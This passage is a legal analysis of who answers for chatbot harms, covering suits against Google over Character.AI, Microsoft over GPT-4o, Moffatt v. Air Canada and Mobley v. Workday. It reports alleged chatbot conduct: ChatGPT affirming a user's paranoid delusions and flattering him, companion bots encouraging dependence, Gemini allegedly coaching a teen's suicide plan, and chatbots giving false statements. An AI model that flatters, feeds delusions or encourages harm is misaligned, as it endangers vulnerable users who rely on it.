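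Google argued that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in Character.AI or shown that Google had helped to integrate one. Conway agreed in part. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, Google had not supplied a component. Conway cited *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which a generic drug maker had copied the wording of other companies' labels. Those companies had not supplied a component merely because the generic maker chose to use identical wording.

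This limit matters for AI research. In 2017 Google researchers, including Shazeer, published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and almost every other current chatbot use. If published research counted as a component, Google could be liable for its competitors' products, and laboratories would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

But Garcia also alleged that Character.AI's model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the company. Conway held that this went beyond the use of public research. On integration, she pointed to the cloud agreement. Garcia alleged that Google's infrastructure was necessary to build and maintain the app, which "wouldn't be a product" without the chips. Conway contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), where a company had designed car seats with the carmaker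 Saturn. The judge in that case found no substantial participation, because most components are designed to work in a particular finished product.

The integration theory looks weak. Chips run whatever software the customer loads onto them, and the app needed them only in the way it needed electricity. The defect Conway identified was the human-like nature of the language model, which did not depend on who supplied the chips. The seat maker in *Bearint* arguably had more influence on the finished car than a cloud supplier has on a chatbot's personality.

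The allegation that Google's own model was inside the app is legally much stronger but harder to prove. Garcia made it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet show. She would have needed evidence that the founders took code or a trained model with them when they left Google, or that Google had allowed them to use it. If the founders rebuilt the system from published papers and their own expertise, the system would fall under Conway's exception for public technology.

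Goldman objects that the ruling seems to make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for whatever a customer builds with it. He predicts that model builders would respond by offering only their own chatbots, which would concentrate the industry further, although he adds that he is not an expert in product liability. The rule is narrower than he fears, because a general-purpose model that works well in a coding tool does not necessarily become defective when a deployer puts it in a companion app for teenagers. But a model builder cannot be sure which tendencies a jury will call defects. If its model readily claims to be human or encourages dependence, a plaintiff can argue that the model was defective before any deployer used it.

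After its founders left, Character Technologies stopped developing its own models and began using open-source ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. This makes the problem harder for courts. An open-source model resembles published research because anyone can download it, but it is closer to a component than LaMDA's published methods were, because the deployer installs the actual file along with any dangerous tendency it has. A user harmed after the switch would also have more difficulty blaming Google's technology, because the dangerous tendency may have come from the open-source model.

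### Knowing help

For her aiding and abetting claim against Google, Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. She did not have to allege that Google supplied any part of the product.

To meet the knowledge requirement, a plaintiff must show more than that the defendant should have known or recklessly ignored warning signs. Most of the precedents Conway used concern banks whose customers were running frauds. In one, a bank that disregarded unusual activity in a customer's account was not liable. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), the plaintiff could proceed because the bank's fraud investigator had allegedly examined the customer's accounts and quickly concluded that something was wrong.

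Conway thought Garcia's allegations resembled those in *Perlman*. Google employees had researched the dangers of the company's language models, and internal reports allegedly revealed LaMDA's defects. She held that, if this was true, Google plausibly knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Google also argued that nobody can knowingly assist a strict liability wrong, because strict liability does not depend on knowledge. Conway rejected this in a footnote, reasoning that although a maker can be liable without knowing of a defect, a plaintiff can still prove that someone else knew the product was defective and helped to distribute it.

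Her inference about Google's knowledge is open to question because the research concerned LaMDA in or before 2021, whereas Sewell used a different company's app in 2023. Goldman points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google had done about those concerns, or what Character Technologies had changed after its founders left Google. Either company might have believed it had fixed the problem. The Wells Fargo investigator, by contrast, was looking at the accounts the customer used for the fraud.

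Evidence of warnings inside Character Technologies would help a case against Google only if the warnings had reached Google. The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* reports that Character Technologies' employees worried about its products' effect on children before the 2024 deal. If Google learned of those worries while negotiating the deal, that may have been too late to matter in Sewell's case, but it could matter in the case of a child harmed afterwards, while Google was still supplying the company.

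Courts use six factors from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) to decide whether assistance is substantial, including how much help the defendant gave, for how long, and how close its relationship with the wrongdoer was. The defendant in that case kept the books for her partner's burglary business, and she was liable for a murder he committed during a burglary even though she was not there. Conway relied on the amount and duration of Google's help and its close relationship with Character Technologies.

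She also had to distinguish *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the family had not shown that the companies aided and abetted the attack. The platforms treated Islamic State like any other user, and their algorithms matched its posts, like all content, to interested readers. Conway thought Google's cloud service was different because it was available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored it to Character Technologies' needs.

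That difference is real, but it may not be enough. A supplier can tailor computing power to a customer's size and software without knowing or caring whether the customer checks its users' ages. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court asked whether the defendant had consciously taken part in the wrong, and customised service is at most indirect evidence of that. Two weeks after Conway's ruling, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that gun makers had aided dealers' illegal sales by continuing to supply them. The court was interpreting federal statutes in both cases, but Florida courts use similar principles. Garcia would have had a much stronger claim with an email showing that Google's cloud staff knew children were at risk and decided to keep supplying the computing power.

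### The founders

To pierce the corporate veil, Garcia argued that Character Technologies was the founders' "alter ego", meaning that it had no real existence apart from them. She alleged that they had used it to get around Google's safety rules and then left behind "a shell of a company". She also alleged that they had personally coded much of the model and directed the company's conduct.

Conway let Garcia gather evidence on this theory largely for procedural reasons. Defendants who dispute a court's power over them normally submit sworn statements, which the plaintiff must then answer with evidence. The founders did not address the alter-ego theory in their statements because Garcia's complaint never used the phrase and they had not realised she was relying on it.

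Garcia would probably have struggled on the merits. Character Technologies had raised $193 million from outside investors, who do not usually put that much into a company with no independent existence. Shazeer has said publicly that large companies see too much brand risk in launching anything fun, which supports Garcia's account of why he left. But engineers often leave an employer that will not release their work, which is not a misuse of the corporate form. Florida law also requires the misuse to have caused the injury. The app allegedly caused Sewell's death, and emptying the company afterwards could have harmed Garcia only by making it harder for her to collect damages.

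She did not need veil piercing to hold the founders responsible for their own acts, because a company officer who personally designs a dangerous product or directs careless conduct can be liable for it like anyone else. Her problem was jurisdiction, since she conceded that Florida's ordinary rules gave its courts no power over the two men. A court in their home state would have had that power. Kentucky's attorney general also named both founders in a suit against the company in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The state sued in one of its own courts, so the founders may object to jurisdiction there too.

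### When a buyer inherits liabilities

Plaintiffs could also try to hold a firm like Google liable under successor liability, the rules on when the buyer of a company's assets inherits its liabilities. A company keeps its liabilities when someone buys all its shares. A buyer of assets normally doesn't take on the seller's liabilities, but American courts generally recognise four exceptions. None fits the Character.AI deal well, partly because Google received only a licence and Character Technologies still owned its model.

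A buyer is liable if it agreed, expressly or by implication, to assume the seller's liabilities. A large firm has little reason to accept responsibility for a start-up's past users, so its lawyers will usually state in the contract that it does not.

Courts may treat a sale as a **de facto merger** if it was a merger in substance. They consider whether the staff and business moved to the buyer, whether the seller's shareholders became shareholders in the buyer, and whether the seller promptly closed. Google took the founders and key staff, but it paid cash rather than shares, and Character Technologies continued to run its app for two more years. If a large firm paid in its own shares and the start-up then shut down, a court would be much more likely to treat the deal as a merger.

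The **mere continuation** exception covers a company that is really the seller under a new name, usually with the same owners and directors. It does not apply to Google, which is a much larger company and had its own shareholders long before Character Technologies existed.

**Fraud.** A buyer is liable if the parties made the deal to escape the seller's debts. Garcia's shell-company allegation comes closest to this. Sewell died before the deal, although Garcia did not sue until October 2024, two months after it. But $2.7 billion is hard to call a sham price, and both sides had an obvious commercial motive. Fraud would be more plausible if the money went to shareholders while the company kept too little to pay people it knew it might have harmed.

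Some states go further than these four exceptions. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), the California Supreme Court let a man who had fallen from a ladder sue the company that had bought the ladder maker's business and continued the same product line. The court reasoned that the sale had practically destroyed his remedy against the original maker and that the buyer was benefiting from the original maker's reputation. Florida's Supreme Court refused to adopt this rule in *Bernard v. Kee Manufacturing* (1982), a case about a lawn mower. California's rule would fit a buyer that took over Character.AI's app or brand, but it would not help much against Google, which took over neither.

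### Other licence-and-hire deals

*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* describes the Google deal as part of an emerging pattern, following similar deals between Microsoft and Inflection and between Amazon and Adept. Larger deals came later. The prices below come from press reports, and the companies did not confirm all of them.

| Deal | Price | What moved | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders and most staff; non-exclusive licence | The company, its Pi chatbot and a new business selling to other firms |
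| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive and most staff; non-exclusive licence | A much smaller company |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and dozens of staff; non-exclusive licence | The app, the brand, the model and most staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers; non-exclusive licence | The coding product and most staff, which Cognition bought days later |
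| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and many staff; non-exclusive licence | The company and its cloud service |
| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Undisclosed | The chief executive and several engineers; licence | The company and its voice software |

For someone injured by a chatbot, Character.AI and Inflection are the most relevant cases, because both start-ups had a consumer chatbot before the deal and kept it afterwards. They also kept responsibility for past conversations. Cognition soon acquired Windsurf's remaining business, so a claimant relying on successor liability would look first to Cognition. Groq makes chips and sells computing power, so its deal illustrates how large these arrangements can be better than it illustrates the risk to users.

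A licence and a set of job offers can take effect faster than a takeover and may avoid a merger review, which are probably stronger reasons for such deals than avoiding old liabilities. Regulators can still treat such a deal as a merger. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was a merger under UK competition law, then cleared it. The decision would not make Microsoft liable for Inflection's debts, because the competition test depends on who controls a business's capabilities, while the de facto merger test depends more on what happened to the seller and its shareholders.

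In contrast to Windsurf's arrangement, Disney has agreed to buy a licence from Character Technologies, which is bankrupt, without taking on its leading staff.

### What remains after the start-up runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that its chief executive also blamed legal and regulatory "headwinds". The company had a popular app and survived for two years after the Google deal, so calling it a "shell" in 2024 was an exaggeration. But the families who later sued it now have a defendant with much less money.

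An auction in December found two buyers. Disney would pay $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence and some of the company's legal claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs would buy the app, brand and models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part of that bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales will raise about $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts even before any injury award. Google's licence alone had cost about 80 times the value of the Smirks and Pangs bid.

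A bankrupt company normally first pays the costs of the bankruptcy and lenders with security over its assets. Suppose $15 million remained for unsecured creditors, including injured users, and their claims totaled $100 million. A family with a $10 million award would receive $1.5 million. Liability insurance might add to that, but only up to the policy's limit.

The buyers also want protection from the company's existing liabilities. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The bankruptcy is in Delaware, and the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held in a 2003 case about Trans World Airlines that such a sale can free a buyer from claims that would otherwise follow the business. This could defeat a successor liability claim against Smirks and Pangs even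 in California, although a company that continues the same app under the same name is the kind of buyer *Ray v. Alad* was meant to cover.

A lack of notice can limit this protection. In 2016 another federal appeals court held that General Motors' bankruptcy sale could not bar claims by certain owners of cars with faulty ignition switches, because the company had known about the fault and had not given them proper notice. A parent who has never connected a child's injury with Character.AI might make a similar argument. The sale order would also not protect the new owner, Smirks and Pangs, from liability for what it does with the app after taking over. Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

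According to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026), forty states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction rules. The judge said he would overrule the objections, but the company removed from the final rules a clause that would have treated creditors' silence as consent to the sale. This matters to injured users because consent is one of the grounds on which a bankruptcy court can sell property free of someone's claim, and many families would not have known they needed to respond. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

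A bankrupt company may also be able to recover money it paid out earlier. Press reports in 2024 said that much of Google's $2.7 billion went to buying out Character Technologies' shareholders. The law on fraudulent transfers can require recipients to return money if the company received less than fair value for it and kept too little to meet its likely debts, even if nobody intended to cheat. Federal bankruptcy law covers transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing, and the company filed about ten weeks after the second anniversary of the deal's announcement. State laws often allow four years, and a bankruptcy estate can use them. The claim would normally belong to the estate, not to individual families, so families have an interest in which legal claims the company sells. The claim would also be hard to win if the company still had adequate funds in 2024, as its two further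 years in business suggest.

Bankruptcy gives plaintiffs more reason to pursue solvent co-defendants, because it automatically pauses most private suits against the bankrupt company but usually not against anyone else in the same case. Google still might not have to pay the whole award. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage of fault, including in product cases, so a family that proved Google 20% responsible for a $10 million loss would collect $2 million from Google and have to seek the rest in the bankruptcy case.

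### The settlement and the suits that followed

Garcia and the other early plaintiffs avoided this problem because they settled nine months before the bankruptcy. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle five cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. The filings described a "settlement in principle" and contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan's (2026) *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

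The settlement terms are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether Google paid anything or how much. That Google settled is poor evidence that it expected to lose. If the case had continued, Google would have had to hand over internal research on LaMDA and records of its relationship with the start-up, and it might have paid to avoid that even if it thought the claims were bad. No jury considered whether Character.AI contained a Google component, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

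Later plaintiffs have differed on whether to sue Google. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders the day after the settlement became public but did not name Google. The state's case concerns how the company marketed the app and collected children's data, so a supplier of chips or earlier research is a less natural defendant than it was in Garcia's case.

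Other families are suing Google over its own chatbot. A North Carolina couple allege that Google carelessly put a dangerous version of Gemini on school laptops and that the chatbot "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) also reported on the suit in November. Google both built and deployed Gemini, so the parents do not need to rely on the component-parts rule or prove that Google knowingly helped another company.

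Shazeer has since moved again, to OpenAI, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Hiring him does not make OpenAI responsible for Character.AI, because an employer is responsible for what its staff do in their work for it. Any liability for his decisions at Character Technologies stays with him and that company.

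## The Adams estate's suit against Microsoft: when an investor answers for a chatbot

Megan Garcia sued Google mainly as a supplier. Suzanne Adams's estate instead alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, approved the release of the model that fed her son's delusions.

Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. In early August 2025, Soelberg beat and strangled her and then killed himself. For months he had been telling ChatGPT that people were watching him and trying to kill him. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that ChatGPT allegedly replied that he had survived more than ten attempts on his life, including one with poisoned sushi in Brazil. It also allegedly told him that his mother's blinking printer was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over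 murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*.

Soelberg posted hours of video of these conversations. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) notes that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history, so the estate does not yet know whether the unpublished chats contain any.

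First County Bank, the estate's executor, sued in San Francisco on 11 December 2025 for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch the model, GPT-4o, a day before a Google release in May 2024, and that Sam Altman personally overrode safety objections. Microsoft allegedly approved the launch "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". The bank is also suing twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. OpenAI told reporters in July 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

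### Why shareholders normally owe nothing more

A company's debts are its own, so an investor normally risks only the money it put in. This rule lets people hold small stakes in businesses they do not run and could not realistically monitor. Until 1931, however, California made each shareholder liable for a proportionate share of a company's debts.

The rule does not protect an investor that itself takes part in a dangerous decision. The leading case on direct participation is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A chemical company had polluted a site in Michigan, and the federal government wanted its former parent, CPC International, to pay for the clean-up. The Supreme Court held that owning the company and putting its own people on the board was not enough to make CPC liable. Parents normally watch a subsidiary's performance, approve its budget and set general policies. Courts presume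 that someone who works for both companies is acting for the subsidiary when he makes its decisions.

CPC would be liable, however, if it had itself managed the plant's handling of pollution. The Supreme Court sent the case back largely because CPC's environmental affairs director had been heavily involved in the plant's environmental decisions without holding any post at the subsidiary. The trial court later found that his involvement did not amount to running the plant.

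*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, but state courts have applied similar reasoning to injuries. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), two workers died in an Illinois refinery fire, and their families blamed budget cuts demanded by the refinery's parent company. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable just for setting a tight budget. It can be liable if it overrides the subsidiary's judgement by specifically directing how to carry out the cuts, and can foresee the injury. By the same reasoning, an investor probably would not be liable just for pressing OpenAI to grow faster, but could be liable for telling it to drop a safety test.

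### Four roles an investor can have

| Role | Likely liability to someone the chatbot harms | Microsoft when GPT-4o launched |
|---|---|---|
| Holding shares | None beyond the investment | Largest investor, with a right to a share of profits |
| Board seat | Low, because directors normally act for the company | Non-voting observer |
| Contractual veto on releases | Low if unused; higher if the investor reviews and approves a release | Member of a joint safety board with uncertain powers |
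| Reselling the model in its own products | A deployer's full liability to its own users | Sold access to GPT-4o through its cloud service |

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and held about 27% of the company after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Neither the size of that stake nor the kind of commercial leverage alleged in a separate suit makes Microsoft liable. In that suit, ChatGPT users accuse Microsoft of forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud service. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Even if the users are right, Microsoft's power over where OpenAI gets its computing is poor evidence that it controls how OpenAI tests a model.

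Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, a period that includes the launch. An observer can attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote, so the seat could help the estate prove what Microsoft knew, though not that Microsoft decided anything.

The joint safety board is much more important. In an October 2023 account of its AI safety policies, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had set up a Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review models above agreed levels of capability before release, and that GPT-4 had gone through it. But Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior review. The estate will need to prove that the board reviewed GPT-4o and establish whether Microsoft's members could block a launch or only advise against it.

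The estate's best public evidence is OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which describes the model's risks and testing. In it, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment", Insurance Journal reported. If those employees had no post at OpenAI, they were in the same position as CPC's environmental director, and Microsoft could not easily argue that they were acting for OpenAI. But the acknowledgment does not show what the teams approved or whether anyone told them about the shortened tests.

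Reselling usually carries the most liability of the four roles, but it does little to help the Adams estate's case because Soelberg used ChatGPT, not Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot. If he had used Copilot, Microsoft would have been the deployer and its investment would hardly have mattered. Microsoft's sales of GPT-4o to its own customers mainly suggest a motive for wanting an early launch.

### Finding a duty to Adams

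Even if Microsoft approved the release, the estate has to show that Microsoft owed Adams a duty of care. The estate could argue negligent undertaking, under which a company that takes on safety work for another firm can owe that duty to the people the work is meant to protect.

*Artiglio v. Corning* (1998) is the closest California precedent. Dow Chemical owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, and had studied the toxicity of silicones for that company. Women who said the implants had injured them sued Dow Chemical. The California Supreme Court ruled against them because general research on silicones was too far removed from ensuring that a particular implant was safe. Later that year, in *Dow Chemical v. Mahlum*, Nevada's Supreme Court upheld compensatory damages against Dow Chemical for negligent undertaking.

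The Adams estate has a better argument than the women in *Artiglio* if the joint board reviewed GPT-4o itself shortly before launch. Microsoft can reply that its review added no danger because OpenAI would have released the model anyway, but that reply fails if OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to release it.

The estate also argues that Microsoft "directly benefited from GPT-4o's commercialization" and "helped bring to market" an unsafe model. This argument resembles a test for strict liability from *Bay Summit v. Shell Oil* (1996), a California case about leaking plumbing made with Shell's plastic. Under that test, a company outside the usual chain of sale can be strictly liable if it profits directly from the product, plays a necessary role in bringing it to market, and has substantial influence over how others make or distribute it. Microsoft's profit share, money and computing power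 may be enough to meet the first two conditions, and the safety board is the obvious evidence for the third. The argument fails if ChatGPT is not a product. The test also would not make an ordinary investment fund liable. In *Arriaga v. CitiCapital* (2008), a California appeal court refused to apply strict liability to companies that had only financed a machine.

Timing may be Microsoft's strongest defence. It allegedly approved GPT-4o in May 2024, but Soelberg's conversations began in early 2025, according to *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, the law firm Hagens Berman's announcement of a separate suit by his estate. OpenAI changed the model repeatedly in between. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations much more widely, and it withdrew an update that it admitted had made the model too flattering. Soelberg's estate blames both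 ChatGPT's memory and its flattery. If Microsoft had no part in the later changes, its approval of the original version may have had little to do with the deaths.

The Adams estate can answer that one defect was present at launch, because it alleges that OpenAI had already instructed GPT-4o not to challenge users' false premises. The estate would still have to prove that a full set of tests would have exposed the danger. Single-question tests could easily miss a delusion that grows over months of conversation.

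### Microsoft's response and the state of the case

Microsoft has said little publicly about the suit. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the bank sued, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). No ruling on its liability had been reported by early December 2026.

One reason is the pause that came with the coordination of the California cases, including this one. The coordination order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists OpenAI companies and Altman, but not Microsoft, as the defendants supporting coordination. But Microsoft was apparently still a defendant on 4 August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in litigation "against OpenAI and Microsoft", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership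 team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Other plaintiffs have been more cautious. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes Microsoft's funding of OpenAI since 2019 but names only OpenAI's foundation, its companies and Altman as defendants. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* lists ten unnamed investors. If plaintiffs do not know who a defendant is or what it did, California lets them sue under a placeholder and add the real name later, sometimes after the normal deadline for suing. That could matter for Microsoft because its part in approving releases is mostly not public, although its investment is.

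### Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation

Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025. Her suit treats Soelberg as another victim of ChatGPT, although he killed his mother. He had asked the chatbot for a clinical evaluation, and it allegedly rated his risk of delusion as "Near zero".

OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the Adams suit in state court. It accused the plaintiffs of shopping for a favourable court and seeking to recover twice for the same events, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 decision, allows a federal court to defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused OpenAI's request on 13 April 2026, writing that the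 company had "repeatedly" misstated the law by treating deference as compulsory, the Daily Journal reported.

He doubted that the Adams case would settle every issue in Lyons's case. ChatGPT might have encouraged Soelberg to harm his mother but not himself, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about one risk but not the other, which would affect the failure-to-warn claims, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

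Microsoft is a defendant in the Adams suit but not in the suit by Soelberg's estate, although The Answer San Diego describes the two as having the same defendants. Hagens Berman, which represents Soelberg's estate, lists the defendants in its suit as OpenAI's foundation and companies, Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. A verdict for Lyons would therefore not bind Microsoft, which could still contest every point in the Adams case. Lyons's lawyers can still subpoena Microsoft's records, which may show what its reviewers knew about the tests.

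### Whether liability would teach investors not to look

If reviewing a model exposes Microsoft to lawsuits that a passive fund avoids, Microsoft's lawyers may advise it to stop reviewing models. OpenAI would then lose a check by outsiders who understand the technology and have money at stake.

Banks have faced a similar kind of liability. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court said that a lender could have to pay for a borrower's pollution if it was involved enough in the borrower's finances to influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste, even if it never used that influence. The judges expected this to make lenders investigate more carefully. Banks complained that it made them avoid risky borrowers and stay out of environmental decisions. In 1996 Congress changed the law so that a lender is liable only if it actually participates in management, not if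 it merely has the power to influence the borrower. Inspecting a site or demanding a clean-up does not count as participation.

A similar rule would make sense for investors in AI companies. They should not become liable for holding an unused veto, reading test results or asking for more tests. Approving a launch while knowing that the company had cut its tests short is different, and the bank accuses Microsoft of doing that.

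A reviewer who honestly but carelessly misses a problem is a harder case. Liability for that mistake would discourage reviews the most, since an investor could avoid it by never looking. That is a good argument for leaving liability with the model builder. But investors might then ask for only a one-page summary to avoid learning too much. Courts can limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as they already do in some other areas of law.

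The objection is also weaker for Microsoft than for most investors. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it needs to know whether the models are safe even if it never has to pay damages for a death involving ChatGPT. A venture fund has no such customers, so it might leave a safety condition out of its funding contract if including one could get it sued.

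## Moffatt v. Air Canada: the business that puts a chatbot in front of customers

Most businesses that add a chatbot to their website did not train the model or invest in the company that did. A customer who gets bad advice from the chatbot will still usually sue the business first, because the customer knows who it is and may have paid it. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal about a plane fare.

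Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the discount within a week and spent months emailing the airline. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused the refund.

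The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly said something untrue or misleading, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty because Moffatt was its customer. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

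Rivers said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline had argued more broadly that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also excuse wrong answers from its human staff, but employers are generally liable for what employees tell customers in the course of their work. The phrase resembles a common clause in airline tariffs (the published terms of carriage) that stops staff from changing the fare rules. Air Canada relied on its tariff but never produced the text, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. An airline that produced the text could try that defence again.

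He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees. The fares listed in the decision produce damages of C$670.88, so two addition errors cost Moffatt C$20.

### What a small-claims ruling is worth

The decision does not bind any court, or even other members of the same tribunal. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. In a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but describes it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

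Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling may not go even that far beyond earlier law, because Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may have come from a script that an employee wrote. A wrong script is easier to call careless than a language model's wrong answer, because someone could have checked the script before customers saw it. Rivers inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the web page that contradicted it, whereas the Georgia judge in *Walters* refused to treat ChatGPT's tendency to make mistakes as proof of negligence.

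The two rulings are still compatible. An airline knows its own fare rules, so it can test a chatbot on them or have the chatbot display the policy page instead of a paraphrase. OpenAI could not have checked in advance everything ChatGPT might write about Mark Walters. Moffatt also had no reason to doubt the answer he got, unlike the journalist who asked ChatGPT about Walters.

A German court has gone further, in a case about a chatbot that certainly runs on a language model. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a temporary order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated posts from Grok's account as xAI's own statements. Neither case shows how to divide responsibility between two companies, because xAI both built and deployed Grok, and in *Moffatt* Rivers never considered who had supplied the airline's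 chatbot.

### Mobley v. Workday: the supplier as an agent

A lawsuit over hiring software shows one way to sue the supplier directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He received only rejections, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

American laws against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made Workday their agent. On this theory the agent is the software company, so nobody has to treat the software as a legal person.

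In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the theory proceed, assuming his allegations were true. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), she reasoned that Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying employers' criteria by rote. By contrast, an employer could use a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 without making the spreadsheet's maker its agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her warning that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about disparate impact, which means practices that disadvantage a protected group, regardless of intent.

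An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but employers cannot see how Workday's software scores applicants. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can turn a feature off, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Workday's recent filings may help Mobley here. The company argues that the applicants' cases differ too much to try together because each customer decides which features to use and how to configure them. Those decisions are also evidence of the customers' control.

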